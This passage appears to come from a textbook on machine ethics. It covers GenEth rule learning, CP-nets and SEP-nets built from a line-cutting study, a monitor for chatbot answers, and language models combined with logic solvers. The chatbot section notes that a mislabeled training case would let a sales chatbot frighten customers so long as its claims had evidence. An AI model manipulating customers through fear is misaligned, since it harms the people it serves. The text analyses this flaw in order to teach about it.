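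The rule for driver assistance has a more dangerous tie. GenEth learned from six cases that an action is preferable if it does better at either staying in lane or preventing harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the car could take control and steer back. Steering back is better for staying in lane, but letting the driver swerve is better for preventing harm, so under the rule each is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson call verdicts on untested cases provisional and expect more cases to refine the rule, but a designer would need to find this case before a car encountered it.

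### Conditional preference networks

Preferences often depend on circumstances, and a conditional preference network, or CP-net, represents this dependence as a graph. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect preferences about the second. Each variable that preferences apply to has a table, which gives its preferred value for every combination of values of the variables it depends on, with everything else held equal.

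Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, give the example of a man who is waiting in line when somebody asks to go ahead of him:

| Where he is | His schedule | What he prefers |
|---|---|---|
| At the airport | On time or late | Refuse |
| Elsewhere | On time | Let them in |
| Elsewhere | Late | Refuse |

If the arrows contain no cycle, a program can quickly find the best outcome by following them and choosing the preferred value at each variable. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes is harder, because the program has to find a chain of single changes, each making the outcome worse, that leads from one to the other. The man's network never compares refusing at the airport with refusing elsewhere. This makes sense because he can't choose where he is standing, just as Ian can't choose whether he is next to a man or a rock.

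### When people accept cutting in line

Awad and colleagues wanted to model how people decide whether someone may break a rule. They recruited 407 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the data from the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport security check, with 25 scenarios in all. In one, a deli customer who has dropped his soup spoon wants a new one. In others, a diabetic urgently needs sugar, or somebody wants to order a sandwich.

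The participants answered yes or no to whether it was acceptable to cut in line. They also rated how much better or worse off cutting in would make the person doing it, the first, middle and last person in line, and everyone in the line combined, on a scale from −50 to +50. Another question was how things would go if everyone in that situation cut in. Half the participants answered these questions before giving their verdicts and half afterwards, but the order had no detectable effect in any scenario.

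The share of people who accepted cutting in line varied by degrees across the scenarios, which doesn't fit a simple rule. "Never cut in line" would have produced low acceptance everywhere, and "you may cut in if you don't want the main service" would have divided the scenarios into clear yeses and noes. The verdicts correlated most strongly with the rating about everyone doing the same. Harm to the people waiting also affected the verdicts, but the benefit to the person cutting in did not.

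Despite this last finding, people may consider urgent need when they imagine everyone doing the same, because letting every diabetic in an emergency go first would rarely delay anyone.

An ordinary CP-net has no place for such estimates, so Awad and colleagues extended it to what they call a SEP-net, for "scenarios, evaluation and preferences":

| Layer | Variables in the study | What an agent does with them |
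|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The place and the reason for cutting in | Takes them as given |
| Evaluation | Effects on the people waiting, and what would happen if everyone did it | Estimates a number for each |
| Preference | Whether cutting in is acceptable | Looks up the preferred answer |

The middle layer represents how an agent weighs consequences for others. Suppose an agent estimates that the first person in line loses 2 points if someone fetches a spoon and 20 points if someone orders a sandwich. If the limit in its table is a loss of 5 points, the agent allows the spoon and refuses the sandwich without having a rule about either. An arrow can also go straight from the place to the verdict, to represent quick judgments made without the estimates. Awad and colleagues added one because verdicts at the airport differed significantly from those at the deli and the bathroom.

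Their network shows which variables affect which, but an agent would also need a way to make the estimates and a complete table of preferences. The table would give a single answer for each combination, even though participants often disagreed. The evidence for some of the arrows may also be weaker than it looks. To test whether the reason for cutting in affects the ratings, Awad and colleagues compared every pair of scenarios on seven ratings, in 2,100 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 105 of these would look significant by chance.

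### Learning a chatbot's rules one case at a time

Companies' codes of conduct tell customer service staff to be honest, but not which sales claims are dishonest. Dyoub and colleagues therefore let a chatbot begin with a few handwritten rules and learn the rest. A trainer enters an answer, some facts about it and a verdict, and the program revises its rule after each case. Their example begins like this:

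| The chatbot's answer | Verdict | Learned rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a product a healthy way to lose weight, without evidence | Unethical | Every answer is unethical |
| Makes a claim with evidence | Not unethical | An answer is unethical if it lacks evidence |
| Says the customer will get fat without the product, which exploits emotions and spreads a false belief | Unethical | No change |
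| Exploits emotions without spreading a false belief | Not unethical | An answer is unethical if it lacks evidence or spreads a false belief |

The first rule is far too broad because the program has not yet received an example of an acceptable answer. The fourth case has a less obvious fault, which is that the trainer's verdict accepts an answer that exploits emotions, although Dyoub and colleagues wanted to teach the chatbot that it is wrong to manipulate customers through fear or sadness. After learning from this verdict, the chatbot could frighten customers as long as it had evidence and said nothing false.

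Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, use a learned rule to monitor a chatbot:

```
unethical(V) <- sensitive_slogan(V),
                not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

A customer asks about a product's features, and the chatbot replies that the product is environmentally friendly. The monitor has this claim on its list of sensitive slogans and no information that it is relevant, so by default negation it treats the claim as irrelevant and labels the answer unethical. If someone adds that the claim is relevant, the monitor removes the label. One could argue that the claim was relevant from the start, since the customer had asked about features. The rule is reasonable, but its result depends on someone telling the monitor whether the claim is relevant.

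If no rule applies, a human expert labels the answer and the system learns a new rule. Dyoub and colleagues had tested the system on only a very small set of examples, and they wrote that no objective, measurable criteria existed for evaluating moral machines.

Learning also weakens any check made before the agent goes into use, because the agent may later acquire rules that nobody checked. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, therefore proposes that agents also check themselves while running and take countermeasures when they violate required properties, which the designer still has to specify.

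### Language models and logic solvers

Language models can now do some of the trainer's work. They can supply causal rules, as in the systems described earlier, and turn people's moral opinions into statements a logic solver can use.

*Are You the A-hole?* (2026) applies this to a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and others vote on who was in the wrong. A language model converts the comments into logical statements and rates their quality. A solver called Z3 combines them into a verdict, giving more weight to better arguments. The solver's verdict differed from the majority's on 372 of 600 posts (62%). Three reviewers judged 50 especially contested posts without seeing the majority verdict or the model's logical statements, and their judgments matched the solver's 86% of the time.

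This is encouraging, but 50 contested posts can't show that all 372 changes were improvements. The paper attributes the changes to votes giving too much weight to poor arguments. If the language model misjudges which arguments are poor, however, the solver will apply the mistake consistently, because it has no other information about their quality.

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, Google's open-weight model Gemma-4 31B writes the competing duties itself. When two duties contradict each other, Z3 can prove that nobody could fulfil both. It would also prove this if the model had invented one of them, so the proof shows that two formulas conflict but not that there is a moral dilemma. According to the paper's subtitle, rewarding models for their own moral arguments makes them "decisive but pliable", so a model can become more willing to give a verdict without holding to it more firmly.

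Legal reasoning is easier to check because the rules are already written in the law. *DeonticBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over rules, includes a reference Prolog program for every problem. It also cites work in which Prolog solvers improved language models' reasoning about statutes. A quarrel on Reddit has no reference program, so researchers have to compare the solver's verdict with additional human opinions.

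### When the verdicts conflict

GenEth treats contradictory verdicts as a sign that the description of the cases leaves something out. This worked for the medicine example, since a slight comfort and the end of debilitating symptoms really are different. But any two cases differ in some way, so if two ethicists simply disagree, the user can always add one of those differences as a new feature. The rule will then encode their disagreement as if it were a fact about the cases.

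Anderson and Anderson reply that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. They add that GenEth can show whether a disagreement concerns the relevant features, their degree or their relative weight. Avoiding disputed decisions is good advice for choosing where to use such machines, but a reminder system already facing a disputed case can't avoid deciding, because notifying someone and not notifying them are both decisions.

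A system that learns from the public can't rely on consensus, because people disagreed to varying degrees even about cutting in line. If it followed the majority, it would treat a scenario that 51% of people accept the same as one that 95% accept.

### From what people accept to what is right

Awad and colleagues describe their study as descriptive ethics, which concerns what people think is right rather than what is right. The difference matters when an agent acts on the results. An agent that copied their participants would give no direct weight to how much the person cutting in stands to gain. A utilitarian would call that a mistake even if people do judge that way, and more data about people's judgments could not settle the dispute.

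Learning from ethicists instead of the public may give better verdicts, but the program can still learn its teachers' mistakes. GenEth detects verdicts that contradict each other, but if all the ethicists make the same mistake in every case, their verdicts are consistent and the program learns the mistake as a rule.

Defenders answer that people can read, challenge and correct a learned rule. In GenEth, a user can trace each clause to the cases that support it. To break the tie over the medicine bottle, for example, the ethicist would add the case with the verdict "notify", and the program would have to tighten the last clause so that giving up a small benefit for nothing no longer satisfied it. A reader of the chatbot's rules can see that they never mention emotions, find the fourth case and change its label. Dyoub and colleagues, like Anderson and Anderson, prefer inductive logic programming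 to statistical methods partly for this reason.

The reply is convincing for faults that appear in the rule, provided someone thinks of the case that reveals them. It is less convincing for the numbers in the duty profiles. The system respects or overrides a patient's refusal depending on whether the medicine's benefit scores 1 or 2, and the rule provides no way to choose between those scores. A nurse who thinks the system was wrong to override a patient may agree with every clause of the rule and still have to dispute the score.
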